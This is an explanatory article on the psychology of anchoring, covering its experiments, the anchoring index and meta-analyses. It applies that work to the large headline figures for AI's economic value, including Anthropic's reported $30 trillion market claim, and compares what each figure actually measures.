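# How anchoring on headline numbers distorts beliefs about the value of transformative AI

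## What is anchoring, and how is it measured?

Anchoring is the shift of a numerical judgment toward a number that a person encountered beforehand, which psychologists call the anchor. They have mostly studied it with quantities that few people know exactly, such as the length of a river or the height of a mountain, but anchors also affect judgments about money. Some of the largest sums now being discussed concern artificial intelligence. *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the AI developer Anthropic was preparing in August 2026 to tell investors that its total addressable market exceeds $30 trillion. A total addressable market (TAM) is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible sale in its market, so the figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

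A figure as large as $30 trillion may affect a reader's own estimate of what AI is worth. By Nolan's comparison, it is roughly equal to the yearly output of the United States and a quarter of the world's. Anthropic's own sales at the end of July were running at about $65 billion a year, or 0.2 percent of that figure. Chang (2026) reported in *Anthropic prepares IPO pitch centered on a $30 trillion AI market* that the company was expected to use the figure to support a high valuation and continued heavy spending on infrastructure. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, compared it with two earlier claims of the same type. Such claims tend to circulate as headline numbers, which are single large figures for AI's value repeated without their range, unit, date or assumptions.

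A venture capitalist whom Nolan interviewed expected professional investors to build their own models and small investors to take the figure more or less at face value. This is a plausible guess about anchoring, but it isn't based on any measurement. A reader who ends up with a high estimate may have started with one or found good reasons for it elsewhere, so it takes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities from anchoring.

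### The standard experiment

In the usual procedure, the experimenter asks participants whether some quantity is higher or lower than a stated number, and then asks for their best estimate. The experimenter randomly assigns each participant a high or a low number. A control group gives an estimate without seeing a number.

Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the number they saw, so a gap between their estimates that is too large to be due to chance must come from the number. The control group provides a baseline, which lets the experimenter tell whether the high number raised estimates, the low number lowered them, or both.

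*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known version. Participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that received 10 and 45 percent in the group that received 65. The article gives no sample size and mentions no control group. The 20-point gap is evidence that the starting numbers influenced the estimates, but without a control group it can't show which number had more influence.

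*Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000) gives two reasons for using anchors that plainly carry no information, such as a number from a spun wheel. If participants agree that the number is irrelevant but it still shifts their estimates, nobody can defend the shift as a sensible use of evidence. An obviously random number also weakens the explanation that participants adjust their estimates because they assume the experimenter had a reason for mentioning it.

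Outside the laboratory, anchors are rarely random. The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* describes a judge weighing mixed evidence with a prosecutor's demand for 34 months in prison still in mind. The prosecutor knows the case but also has a side in it. Similarly, a company that estimates the size of its own market knows the market but has a stake in the number. Chapman and Johnson confine their definition to uninformative numbers, which suits laboratory work, but studying headline numbers requires a wider definition, in which an anchor is any number a person encounters before making a numerical judgment. Under the wider definition, a shift toward an anchor no longer proves a mistake, because the person may have learned something from it.

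The two-step procedure is also artificial because it makes people compare the anchor with the quantity they are estimating. Someone who scrolls past "$30 trillion" on the way to another article makes no such comparison. For them the figure is an incidental anchor, a number that is merely present, and results from the two-step experiment may not carry over.

People can also supply their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same factors in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the first group and 512 for the second. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that students multiplied the first few factors and extrapolated from the result, which is larger when the sequence starts at 8. The correct answer is 40,320, so both medians were far too low.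 Anchoring experiments measure the difference between groups, which can be small even when everyone is wrong.

Writers use "anchoring" loosely. Chapman and Johnson sort its uses into a procedure (showing people a number first), a result (estimates that are too close to that number) and a mental process that might produce the result. An experiment can establish the result without identifying the process behind it. The rest of this section is about the size of the result.

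### The anchoring index

A gap of 20 percentage points is hard to compare with a gap of several thousand feet. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, set out a method that makes the comparison possible. The anchoring index divides the gap between the two groups' estimates by the gap between the anchors:

anchoring index = (high-anchor group's estimate − low-anchor group's estimate) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

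The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the estimates were as far apart as the anchors, as they would be if everyone adopted the number they saw. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

Jacowitz and Kahneman first asked a calibration group to estimate every quantity without seeing an anchor. They used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors, so about 15 in every 100 people who saw no anchor would have guessed above the high one. The high anchor was therefore not absurd, unlike an extreme anchor, which lies far outside the range that people who saw no anchor consider plausible. The experimenters could also restate any anchored estimate as a percentile of the calibration group's estimates, which let them pool results from questions answered in miles, people and feet.

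One of their questions was about the length of the Mississippi. The calibration group's median estimate was 800 miles. People who first considered 70 miles gave a median of 300, and people who first considered 2,000 miles gave 1,500. The anchoring index is the 1,200-mile gap between those two medians divided by the 1,930-mile gap between the anchors, or 0.62. The calibration group provides a baseline, so the index can also be calculated for each anchor separately. The low anchor moved the median 500 miles of a possible 730 (0.68), and the high anchor moved it 700 of a possible 1,200 (0.58). The one-sided index is more relevant to AI because nearly all the headline numbers are high.

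Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, later repeated four of the questions in 36 samples from several countries, a project known as Many Labs. More than 5,000 people answered each question. For the height of Mount Everest the anchors were 2,000 and 45,500 feet. The published paper reports standardized effects for this question and no group averages, but the project's public data put the mean estimates at about 11,800 feet in the low-anchor group and 34,500 feet in the high-anchor group. The calculation runs as follows:

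- Gap between the estimates: 34,500 − 11,800 = 22,700 feet
- Gap between the anchors: 45,500 − 2,000 = 43,500 feet
- Anchoring index: 22,700 ÷ 43,500 ≈ 0.52

The gap between the two groups' estimates was therefore about half the gap between the anchors. The mountain is roughly 29,000 feet high, so the low-anchor group guessed about 17,000 feet too low and the high-anchor group 5,500 feet too high.

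In the replication, Klein and colleagues dropped the higher-or-lower question and gave people the anchor as information, in effect telling them either that Everest is taller than 2,000 feet or that it is shorter than 45,500 feet. Both statements are true, so a person with no idea of the height could reasonably make some use of either. The index of 0.52 therefore combines that reasonable use with any effect of the number itself.

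The same data show why the choice of measure matters. Psychologists often prefer Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers scatter. The Everest effect had a *d* of 0.93 in the original study and 2.23 in the replication, so anchoring appears to have more than doubled. But the index fell from 0.79, based on Jacowitz and Kahneman's original medians of 8,000 and 42,550 feet, to 0.52 in the replication. These results are compatible because the original *d* was converted from a correlation averaged over 15 different questions, and any *d* rises when answers bunch together, even if the anchors move them no further. The choice between means and medians also matters, since a few extreme answers can change a mean substantially. Klein and colleagues had to revise their analysis plan partly because the anchoring questions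 produced such erratic distributions.

The index can make a large effect look small, especially when the anchors are enormous. In a standard experiment about AI, one group would say whether the yearly market for AI will be above or below $30 trillion, a second would do the same with $300 billion, and a third would see no figure. Everyone would then give an estimate. If the anchored groups' medians were $2 trillion and $500 billion, the index would be 1.5 ÷ 29.7, or 0.05, which is close to zero on a scale from 0 to 1, even though one median is four times the other. With anchors this far apart, the ratio between the estimates deserves at least as much attention as the index.

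### What the dollar figures refer to

In that imagined experiment, the quantity is explicitly the yearly market. Headline numbers often appear without an explanation of what they measure, and "the value of AI" can refer to several different kinds of quantity, which also differ in size.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term specifies the scale of the change but no dollar amount, so anyone valuing transformative AI must first choose what to measure.

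*Total addressable market* is hypothetical yearly revenue. Anthropic's version reportedly starts from all the work that AI models could do.

*Contribution to GDP* is the amount by which a country's output in a given year exceeds what it would have been without AI. Like a TAM, it is a yearly flow, and much of the commentary on the $30 trillion compared that figure with GDP. The comparison conveys scale, but a TAM and GDP count different things. GDP adds up value added, which is sales minus what firms buy from other firms. If an AI developer sells $100 of services and pays $60 of that to a data center operator that buys nothing from other firms, the two firms report $160 of revenue, but their value added is $100. If the customer has simply stopped paying someone else $100 for the same work, GDP may hardly change.

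*Company valuation* is what the whole company is worth at one moment, usually the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Nolan cites a reported valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic's planned share offering. Unlike a flow, this amount does not recur each year.

The *present value* of a flow of future money is the single amount it is worth today. Calculating it requires discounting, which reduces the value of future payments because people value later and less certain money less than money in hand. At a discount rate *r*, the present value of a payment due in *t* years is the payment divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*. At 8 percent a year, $1 trillion due in ten years is worth about $463 billion now.

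A single stream of money can therefore produce very different headlines. Take a benefit of $1 trillion a year that lasts ten years, with each payment at the end of the year:

| Way of stating the benefit | Figure |
|---|---|
| Yearly flow | $1 trillion a year |
| Cumulative total over ten years | $10 trillion |
| Present value at a 3 percent discount rate | $8.5 trillion |
| Present value at 8 percent | $6.7 trillion |
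| Present value at 8 percent, if the benefit starts ten years later | $3.1 trillion |

The first four rows describe identical payments, and in the last, the same payments come later. A cumulative total grows with every year included, so it means little without its period. A present value depends on the discount rate and the start date. A yearly flow omits how long the money lasts. Someone who reads "$10 trillion" in one article and "$1 trillion a year" in another could conclude that the two forecasters disagree tenfold, when they may agree.

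Getting from a TAM to a company's value takes still more assumptions. Suppose a company won 1 percent of a $30 trillion market, giving it revenue of $300 billion a year. If it kept a quarter of that as profit, earned the same profit every year forever, and investors discounted those profits at 8 percent a year, the company would be worth about $940 billion. With 5 percent of the same market and the other assumptions unchanged, it would be worth about $4.7 trillion.

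## What do the largest figures for AI's value measure?

The $30 trillion claim is the newest in a series of very large figures for AI, and the older ones measure different things. Two consulting firms and a bank published three of the most widely repeated figures between 2017 and 2023. Those three measure output or productivity rather than any company's revenue.

### Estimates by consultancies and banks

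In *Sizing the prize* (2017), the accounting and consulting firm PwC estimated that AI could make world GDP in 2030 up to 14 percent higher than it would otherwise be, a gain of $15.7 trillion in 2016 prices. Its economists first estimated how far AI would raise productivity and improve products, then put those effects into a model of the world economy in which prices, wages and trade adjust. Higher productivity accounted for $6.6 trillion of the gain, and the other $9.1 trillion came from consumers buying more as products became better and more personalized. PwC warned that the gain might not be visible in growth statistics, because other forces could offset it.

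People who repeat the figure tend to say that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, which changes "could" to "will" and drops "up to". This wording also sounds like a running total, but PwC meant the extra output in the single year 2030. If the extra output rose in a straight line from zero in 2017, the running total by 2030 would be about $110 trillion, so leaving out details can make an estimate look too small as well as too large. PwC's later *Value in Motion* (2025) replaced the single number with three scenarios for the decade to 2035, in which AI adds 15, 8 or 1 percentage points to world output. Which scenario occurs depends largely on trust in the technology and cooperation between countries.

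In *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that AI that produces text, images or code could be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. McKinsey listed 63 business uses for it, such as answering customers' questions and writing software, estimated what each could save or earn for the companies that adopted it, and added up the results. The range is the yearly benefit once companies have adopted these uses, whenever that happens. It isn't a contribution to GDP, since some of a company's added sales may come from competitors.

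The same document gives a range of $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion when it includes time saved on work outside the 63 uses, and $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion when it also adds older kinds of AI. A writer looking for a single figure could choose $2.6 trillion or $25.6 trillion without misquoting McKinsey. McKinsey's later *Superagency in the workplace* (2025) gives only the top of the range for the 63 uses, $4.4 trillion, as the long-term opportunity. Its newer *Agents, robots, and us* (2025) estimates about $2.9 trillion for the United States alone by 2030, provided that companies reorganize their work around the technology.

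*The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), by the Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Kodnani, estimates that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion a year, over ten years. People who repeat the figure rarely mention that the ten years start when adoption becomes widespread, which need not be 2023. Briggs and Kodnani judged which tasks in hundreds of occupations generative AI could do, and concluded that it could take over about a quarter of current work. They then assumed that most displaced workers would find other jobs. Their central case for the United States was an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year, but their range ran from 0.3 to about 3.

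When Goldman's economists revised their growth forecasts later in 2023, they added only 0.4 percentage points to yearly US growth by 2034, and smaller amounts elsewhere. This was what they expected to happen, whereas the 7 percent was a scenario, a result that follows if certain conditions hold. In 2025 they made another conditional estimate, that generative AI would raise productivity in rich countries by about 15 percent once fully adopted.

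### Russell's $13.5 quadrillion

None of those three estimates describes transformative AI. A 7 percent gain over a decade would not be a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to value a change of that size in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell supposed that human-level AI could give everyone on Earth a standard of living considered respectable in rich countries. World GDP would then have to rise about tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year.

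To turn the extra income into one sum, Russell took its present value at a discount rate of 5 percent. The present value of a constant yearly payment that lasts forever is the payment divided by the discount rate:

($750 trillion − $76 trillion) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $13,500 trillion, or $13.5 quadrillion

Much of the figure's size comes from stating a flow as a stock, since dividing by 0.05 multiplies the annual amount by 20. Valued the same way, today's GDP of $76 trillion a year would be worth about $1.5 quadrillion. The $13.5 quadrillion should be compared with that total, which is about a ninth as large, rather than with a single year's GDP.

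The result also depends on the discount rate and the date the extra income starts, which people leave out when they quote it. At a discount rate of 3 percent, it would be $22.5 quadrillion. At 5 percent, but with the income starting 30 years later, it would be $3.1 quadrillion. Russell was illustrating how much is at stake if human-level AI succeeds, and did not estimate the chance that it will or when the income would begin. He has repeated the original figure, with the same reasoning, in later writing and talks.

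### The market claims of SpaceX and Anthropic

The figures that companies put forward in 2026 are about revenue. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that also owns the AI developer xAI, filed its prospectus on May 20. As Lichtenberg (2026), in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*, reported, the company called this "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history" and divided it as follows:

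| Part of the market | Claimed yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| AI: business applications | $22.7 trillion |
| AI: infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| AI: consumer subscriptions | $760 billion |
| AI: digital advertising | $600 billion |
| Satellite internet and mobile service | $1.6 trillion |
| Space | $370 billion |

Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) puts the AI rows at about $26.5 trillion, or 93 percent of the total. Business applications make up four-fifths of the total, and the rockets and satellites SpaceX is known for account for about 7 percent. All of these amounts exclude China and Russia, though the headline version omits this restriction.

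*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who put yearly spending on business software outside China at almost $1.5 trillion. SpaceX's figure for business applications, $22.7 trillion, is about 15 times as large. The gap makes sense only if AI is sold in place of something other than software, most obviously labor.

Anthropic's reported figure also counts human labor rather than software spending, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*. Alex Brunicki, the venture capitalist whom Nolan interviewed, described the figure as roughly the value of the human labor that AI systems could replace in law, accounting, engineering and outsourced office work. This is an outside investor's interpretation. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经) noted in *Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事*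 (2026) that, as of September 14, Anthropic had not published any method for calculating the figure.

World GDP is about $120 trillion, and the International Labour Organization estimates that workers receive a little over half of it. By this rough calculation, a $30 trillion market would equal nearly half of what the world's workers earn.

### From the value of work to revenue

Current wages put a price on the work, but estimating AI sellers' revenue from them takes several more steps. The first is to account for the price of AI. An employer who pays as much for an AI system as for the employee it replaces saves nothing, so has little reason to switch. If AI did all $30 trillion of the work for a tenth of the wages, sellers would collect $3 trillion, and the remaining $27 trillion would go to employers and their customers. Employers might buy more work at the lower price, which would raise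 sellers' revenue, but the original wage bill isn't enough to estimate by how much.

Which sellers get the money then depends on competition. Brunicki expected specialized models built on cheaper open-source systems to put pressure on Anthropic. Yicai described how a saving on wages might be divided: the employer keeps some as profit, some goes to cloud providers and companies that build specialized AI agents, and some returns to customers as competition lowers prices. The developer of the underlying model gets only part of what is left.

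A TAM calculated this way is therefore a very high ceiling on revenue, but not on AI's benefits. If cheap AI made good legal advice available to people who now go without, they would gain a benefit that no existing wage bill includes. Even if $30 trillion is an absurd sales forecast, AI could be worth more or less than that to society.

Companies have defined their markets this generously before. Uber reached its $6 trillion figure in 2019 by valuing every mile that people travel in private cars and on public transport, as The Next Web recounts, and the office-rental company WeWork claimed a $3 trillion market in an offering it later abandoned. The most prominent critic of the newer claims is Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), he called a $22 trillion market for xAI "more hallucination than estimate",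 but agreed that any discussion of AI as a business has to start with the size of the total market.

One of Damodaran's two ways of valuing an AI company is to start from its market price and work out the revenue that would justify it. Assuming a 30 percent after-tax margin and a required return of 10 percent a year, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $1.2 trillion in ten years to be worth $2 trillion today, or close to $2 trillion if the market took 15 years to mature. The AI industry as a whole, which Damodaran priced at $5 trillion with a 20 percent margin, would need annual revenue of $5 trillion in ten years or more than $8 trillion in 15.

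In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) calculate that Anthropic would need $519 billion in annual revenue by 2031 to justify its price. The assumptions in their footnote give about $640 billion if the starting value is $2 trillion, and give $519 billion only if it is about $1.6 trillion, which is within the range of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion that they mention. Either figure is about 2 percent of a $30 trillion market. The calculations don't estimate how likely Anthropic is to reach that revenue. For comparison, the company has reportedly projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028.

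### Anthropic's prospectus and the spending commitments

Before Anthropic filed publicly, The Next Web suggested testing the $30 trillion figure by whether it appeared in the prospectus, and in what words. A figure in a filing has a different standing from one in a private pitch because a company is legally answerable for what it files. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes the information as incomplete and subject to change and leaves the share price blank. It also carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy, so a market estimate does not gain the regulator's approval by appearing there.

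The reports of a $30 trillion market date from August and September and relied on unnamed people who said the numbers could still change, so they are not evidence of what the October filing contains. Bernstein and Cummings, writing four days after the filing, used its figures for revenue and computing costs but did not mention a $30 trillion market. This omission doesn't prove that the figure is absent, but anyone who attributes it to the prospectus should be able to quote the passage.

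The filing does contain large numbers for Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power. Bernstein and Cummings put these at $795 billion over ten years, $516 billion of which the company can't readily cancel. Fried quoted an investor, Tomasz Tunguz, who put them at $637 billion. Neither account reconciles the two totals. They differ by more than $150 billion even though they come from the same document, which shows how much the total depends on which contracts a person counts.

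The largest spending figure in circulation has the same problem. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* reports that Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in late October 2026. The count covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases that run for up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. Because the total spans many years, comparing it with one year's revenue makes the gap look wider than it is.

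The figure for Anthropic's commitments also measures cost. Large commitments show that executives expect AI to earn a great deal, or that they fear falling behind, but a company can commit money to something that turns out to be worth less than it cost. Adding Anthropic's commitments to the $3 trillion could also count some spending twice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply computing power to Anthropic, so the cost of one data center could appear in both totals.

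### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a far smaller estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labor and capital used.

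The method uses a result known as Hulten's theorem. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain in productivity is approximately the share of the economy that those tasks represent, multiplied by the average saving on them. Acemoglu filled in the formula from published studies:

- AI could affect tasks that make up 19.9 percent of the economy.
- Companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent.
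- AI would cut labor costs on these tasks by 27 percent. Labor is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving would be 14.4 percent.
- Productivity gain: 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 percent.

Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53 percent, arguing that the available studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. GDP would rise somewhat more than productivity, by roughly 0.9 to 1.6 percent over the decade, because companies would also invest more. The journal *Economic Policy* published the paper in 2025 with the main estimate unchanged.

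Because the inputs are multiplied together, moderate changes to each have a large combined effect. If AI could affect half of the economy, if half of that were profitable to automate, and if labor costs fell by half, the same formula would give about 6.7 percent, ten times Acemoglu's result. Much of the criticism concerns these inputs. The 23 percent comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied which visual tasks were worth automating with computer vision at the costs of the time. The 27 percent is the average from two studies of writing and customer support that used systems from 2023 or earlier. AI models have since become much more capable, so all three inputs are probably too low for the rest of the decade.

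Aghion and Bunel made the most direct reply in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). They kept Acemoglu's formula but drew its inputs from a wider set of studies, partly because falling computing costs should make more tasks worth automating. Their median estimate was an extra 0.68 percentage points of productivity growth each year, which compounds to about 7 percent over a decade. This is easy to confuse with Acemoglu's 0.66, which is the total for ten years. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, and the low end is almost exactly Acemoglu's figure converted to an annual rate.

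Other critics object to what the formula leaves out. Briggs argued in Goldman Sachs's *Gen AI: too much spend, too little benefit?* (2024) that automation also frees workers for new tasks, and predicted a 9 percent rise in US productivity over the decade. Acemoglu had set aside new products and faster scientific research as unlikely to matter much within ten years. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes, so it can't be used to rule out large ones. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), examined economic models in which AI replaces human labor broadly, including in research. They concluded that growth above 30 percent a year was plausible in that case, though they cautioned against high confidence in it. Acemoglu's estimate is informative about AI that does a modest share of existing tasks more cheaply, but it offers little evidence about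 transformative AI, which the method excludes.

More recent estimates fall between these positions. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in 2025 that AI would raise US GDP 1.5 percent by 2035 and nearly 3 percent by 2055. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth over the medium term, depending on how quickly companies adopt it.

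### The figures side by side

In the table, a ceiling is the most that sellers could collect, a scenario depends on stated conditions, and a forecast is what its authors expect. Two rows fit none of these categories, and the last column describes them separately.

| Source | Figure | Unit | Period | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2017 | Up to $15.7 trillion (14%) | World GDP, 2016 prices | The year 2030 | Scenario |
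| PwC, 2025 | 1, 8 or 15 percentage points | World output | Decade to 2035 | Scenarios |
| McKinsey, 2023 | $2.6–4.4 trillion | Benefit to companies from 63 uses | Each year, once adopted | Scenario |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | 7% (almost $7 trillion) | World GDP | Ten years from widespread adoption | Scenario |
| Goldman Sachs, late 2023 | 0.4 percentage points | Yearly US growth | By 2034 | Forecast |
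| Russell, 2019 | $13.5 quadrillion | Present value of extra world income | Forever, with no delay | Scenario |
| SpaceX, 2026 | $28.5 trillion, of which AI $26.5 trillion | Revenue of all sellers, without China and Russia | Each year | Ceiling |
| Anthropic, 2026 (reported) | More than $30 trillion | Revenue of all sellers | Each year | Ceiling |
| Damodaran, 2026 | $5 trillion to more than $8 trillion | Revenue of the AI industry | Yearly, in 10 to 15 years | Threshold that would justify current prices |
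| Bloomberg's count, 2026 | More than $3 trillion | Spending by five companies | Many years; leases up to 30 | Commitments, partly unrelated to AI |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | At most 0.66% | US productivity | Ten years in total | Forecast |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68 percentage points (0.07–1.24) | Productivity growth | Each year for ten years | Forecast |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 1.5% | US GDP | By 2035 | Forecast |
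| International Monetary Fund, 2026 | 0.1–0.8 percentage points | World growth | Each year, medium term | Scenarios |

Only some of these rows conflict. The estimates of output and productivity can all be restated as a percentage gain over about ten years. Most then fall between roughly 1 and 15 percent, though some cover the United States and others the world. That wide range reflects disagreement about how much work AI will take over and how soon. The $30 trillion figure cannot be put on that scale because it is the price of the work itself, not the gain from having AI do it.

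## How strong is anchoring, and when does it weaken?

Anchoring effects are large on average, but they vary so much between settings that the average is a poor guide to any single case. The effect of a claim such as Anthropic's on a reader's estimate probably depends on how the reader comes across the number.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, combines 2,601 effect sizes from many studies, 1,280 of which compare a high anchor with a low one. The average Hedges' *g* was 0.825. Like Cohen's *d*, Hedges' *g* divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of individual answers, but it also corrects for small samples.

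Suppose the answers in both groups follow a bell curve, and someone picks one person at random from each. With a *g* of 0.825, the person who saw the high anchor gives the larger estimate about 72 percent of the time. Without anchoring, the figure would be 50 percent.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the average is narrow, from 0.765 to 0.884, but the next study's result could still fall far outside it, because individual results differ much more than they would by chance. The I² statistic, which estimates the share of variation between results that comes from real differences between studies rather than sampling error, is about 94 percent.

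Published averages also tend to be too high, because researchers and journals are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias in this literature, but the anchoring effect remained large after they corrected for it. An earlier version of their paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, described the reduction from correcting for this bias as small.

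They also found conditions under which the effect shrinks or disappears:

- The number is an incidental anchor, one that is merely present.
- It measures something other than the quantity people have to estimate.
- It comes from a random process.
- Participants can earn money for accurate answers.
- The experimenter takes steps to counter the bias, such as warning people about it.
- The anchor comes with information about direction, such as a statement that the true value is lower.

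These are comparisons between studies, and studies that paid their participants may have differed from the rest in other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a more direct test, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people that varied such features. Anchors had weaker effects when they carried less information about the answer or when people received help against the bias. More extreme anchors had stronger effects, as did those people saw while their attention was under strain. Payment and information about direction made little or no difference, so their apparent influence in the wider literature may come from other differences between the studies.

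The condition about different quantities matters for AI because the published figures use so many different units. Someone who reads about a $30 trillion market would probably anchor on that figure less when estimating the percentage AI will add to GDP than when estimating the yearly revenue of AI companies. The GDP estimate requires switching from dollars of revenue to a growth rate.

### Numbers that are merely present

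Critcher and Gilovich (2008) reported in *Incidental Environmental Anchors* that a number could influence people who had no reason to think about it. In one of their experiments, participants read about a new smartphone and estimated what share of its sales would come from one region. The phone was called the P17 for some participants and the P97 for others, and those who read about the P97 gave higher estimates. The effect was modest, with a *d* of about 0.3 in a sample of roughly 200.

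A second Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 2018 with more than 6,800 people. The *d* fell to 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero even in a sample that large. The first Many Labs project, also a large replication, had found strong ordinary anchoring in estimates of Everest's height, but the second found almost no effect when the number was part of a product's name.

A number can influence people's decisions even when nobody asks them to compare it with the quantity they are judging, according to research on legal decisions. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 studies in which 8,549 participants set damages or prison terms. In some studies, participants first said whether the right amount was higher or lower than the anchor, while in others they only read the number in the case materials before deciding. Measured against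 control groups, the effect was almost the same with the comparison question (*d* = 0.59) as without it (*d* = 0.58). In studies that compared high anchors with low ones, the effect was larger with the question (*d* = 1.06) than without it (*d* = 0.78), but chance could explain that difference.

The numbers in the legal studies were much more relevant to the task than a phone's name. A plaintiff's demand for damages is in the same unit as the award and concerns the same case, and participants read it while deciding the award. They had reason to consider it even if nobody told them to.

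A trillion-dollar figure in a headline may have very little effect on someone who only glimpses it, much like the name of the phone. An investor who reads the figure in a pitch while deciding what to pay for shares is closer to a juror reading a demand. An analyst whose manager asks whether $30 trillion is too high is in the same position as a participant in the standard anchoring experiment. This is an inference from studies about phones and court cases, but it suggests that the number of people who saw a headline is a poor measure of how many beliefs it changed.

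### What people will pay

Economists have been especially interested in whether anchors change what people will pay, because standard theory assumes people know roughly how much they want something.

The best-known evidence that arbitrary numbers affect what people will pay comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). In the experiment, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number, a government identity number, into a price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each. A random procedure could commit a student to buying one of the products based on either answer, so their choices had consequences.

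Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. If the digits were spread evenly, the two groups' anchors differed by about $80, which gives an anchoring index of roughly 0.5. The keyboard showed the largest effect of the six products. For the chocolates, the averages were $21 and $10, an index of about 0.14. Each fifth of the class contained only about 11 students, so these averages are rough.

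The students were much more consistent about which products they preferred. More than 95 percent valued the keyboard more than a cheaper computer accessory, whatever their digits were. Ariely and colleagues called this combination "coherent arbitrariness" because the general level of people's prices depends on an accident, but the prices keep a sensible order. An economist who saw only the order could easily think that stable preferences produced it.

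A second experiment ruled out the possibility that students didn't know the products. The researchers played 132 people an unpleasant noise, then asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for 10 cents and another whether they would for 50 cents. A third group was given no price. Everyone then named the payment they would need to hear the noise for various lengths of time. The averages were 40 cents after the low anchor, 60 cents after the high one and 44 cents without an anchor. The gap between the anchored groups was about half the gap between the anchors, and most of it came from the high anchor. The effect did not fade as people heard the noise repeatedly.

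Later attempts to find the same effect have had mixed results. Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Anchoring and Cognitive Ability*, used a very similar procedure in Sweden and found a weaker effect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found only very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. (WTP and WTA stand for willingness to pay and willingness to accept, the most a buyer would give and the least a seller would take.) Ioannidis and Offerman (2020) found no effect on the price at which people would sell a bottle of wine.

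Both experiments that found little or no anchoring generated the anchor by rolling dice in front of the participants. The original used social security numbers, and the successful Swedish replication used the local equivalent. Perhaps dice make it more obvious that the number is meaningless, which would fit the weaker effects of random anchors in the meta-analysis. But the dice experiments also asked people for selling prices, while the original asked what they would pay, so the dice may not be the reason. A 1999 experiment by Chapman and Johnson also counts against the idea that people follow their social security digits because they think the digits are informative. About a third of the participants said the digits were informative, but the digits had less influence on them than on the others.

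*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021), a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people will pay or accept, found a moderate average effect and described it as an upper bound. This conclusion is much more cautious than the one about anchoring in general. One likely reason is that people pricing chocolates usually have other information to use, such as shop prices, whereas few have any idea how many babies are born each day.

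Most readers know very little about the size of a future AI market, so the general result on anchoring is probably the better guide to how they estimate it. Buying AI shares is closer to the experiments on prices, where the evidence for anchoring is weaker.

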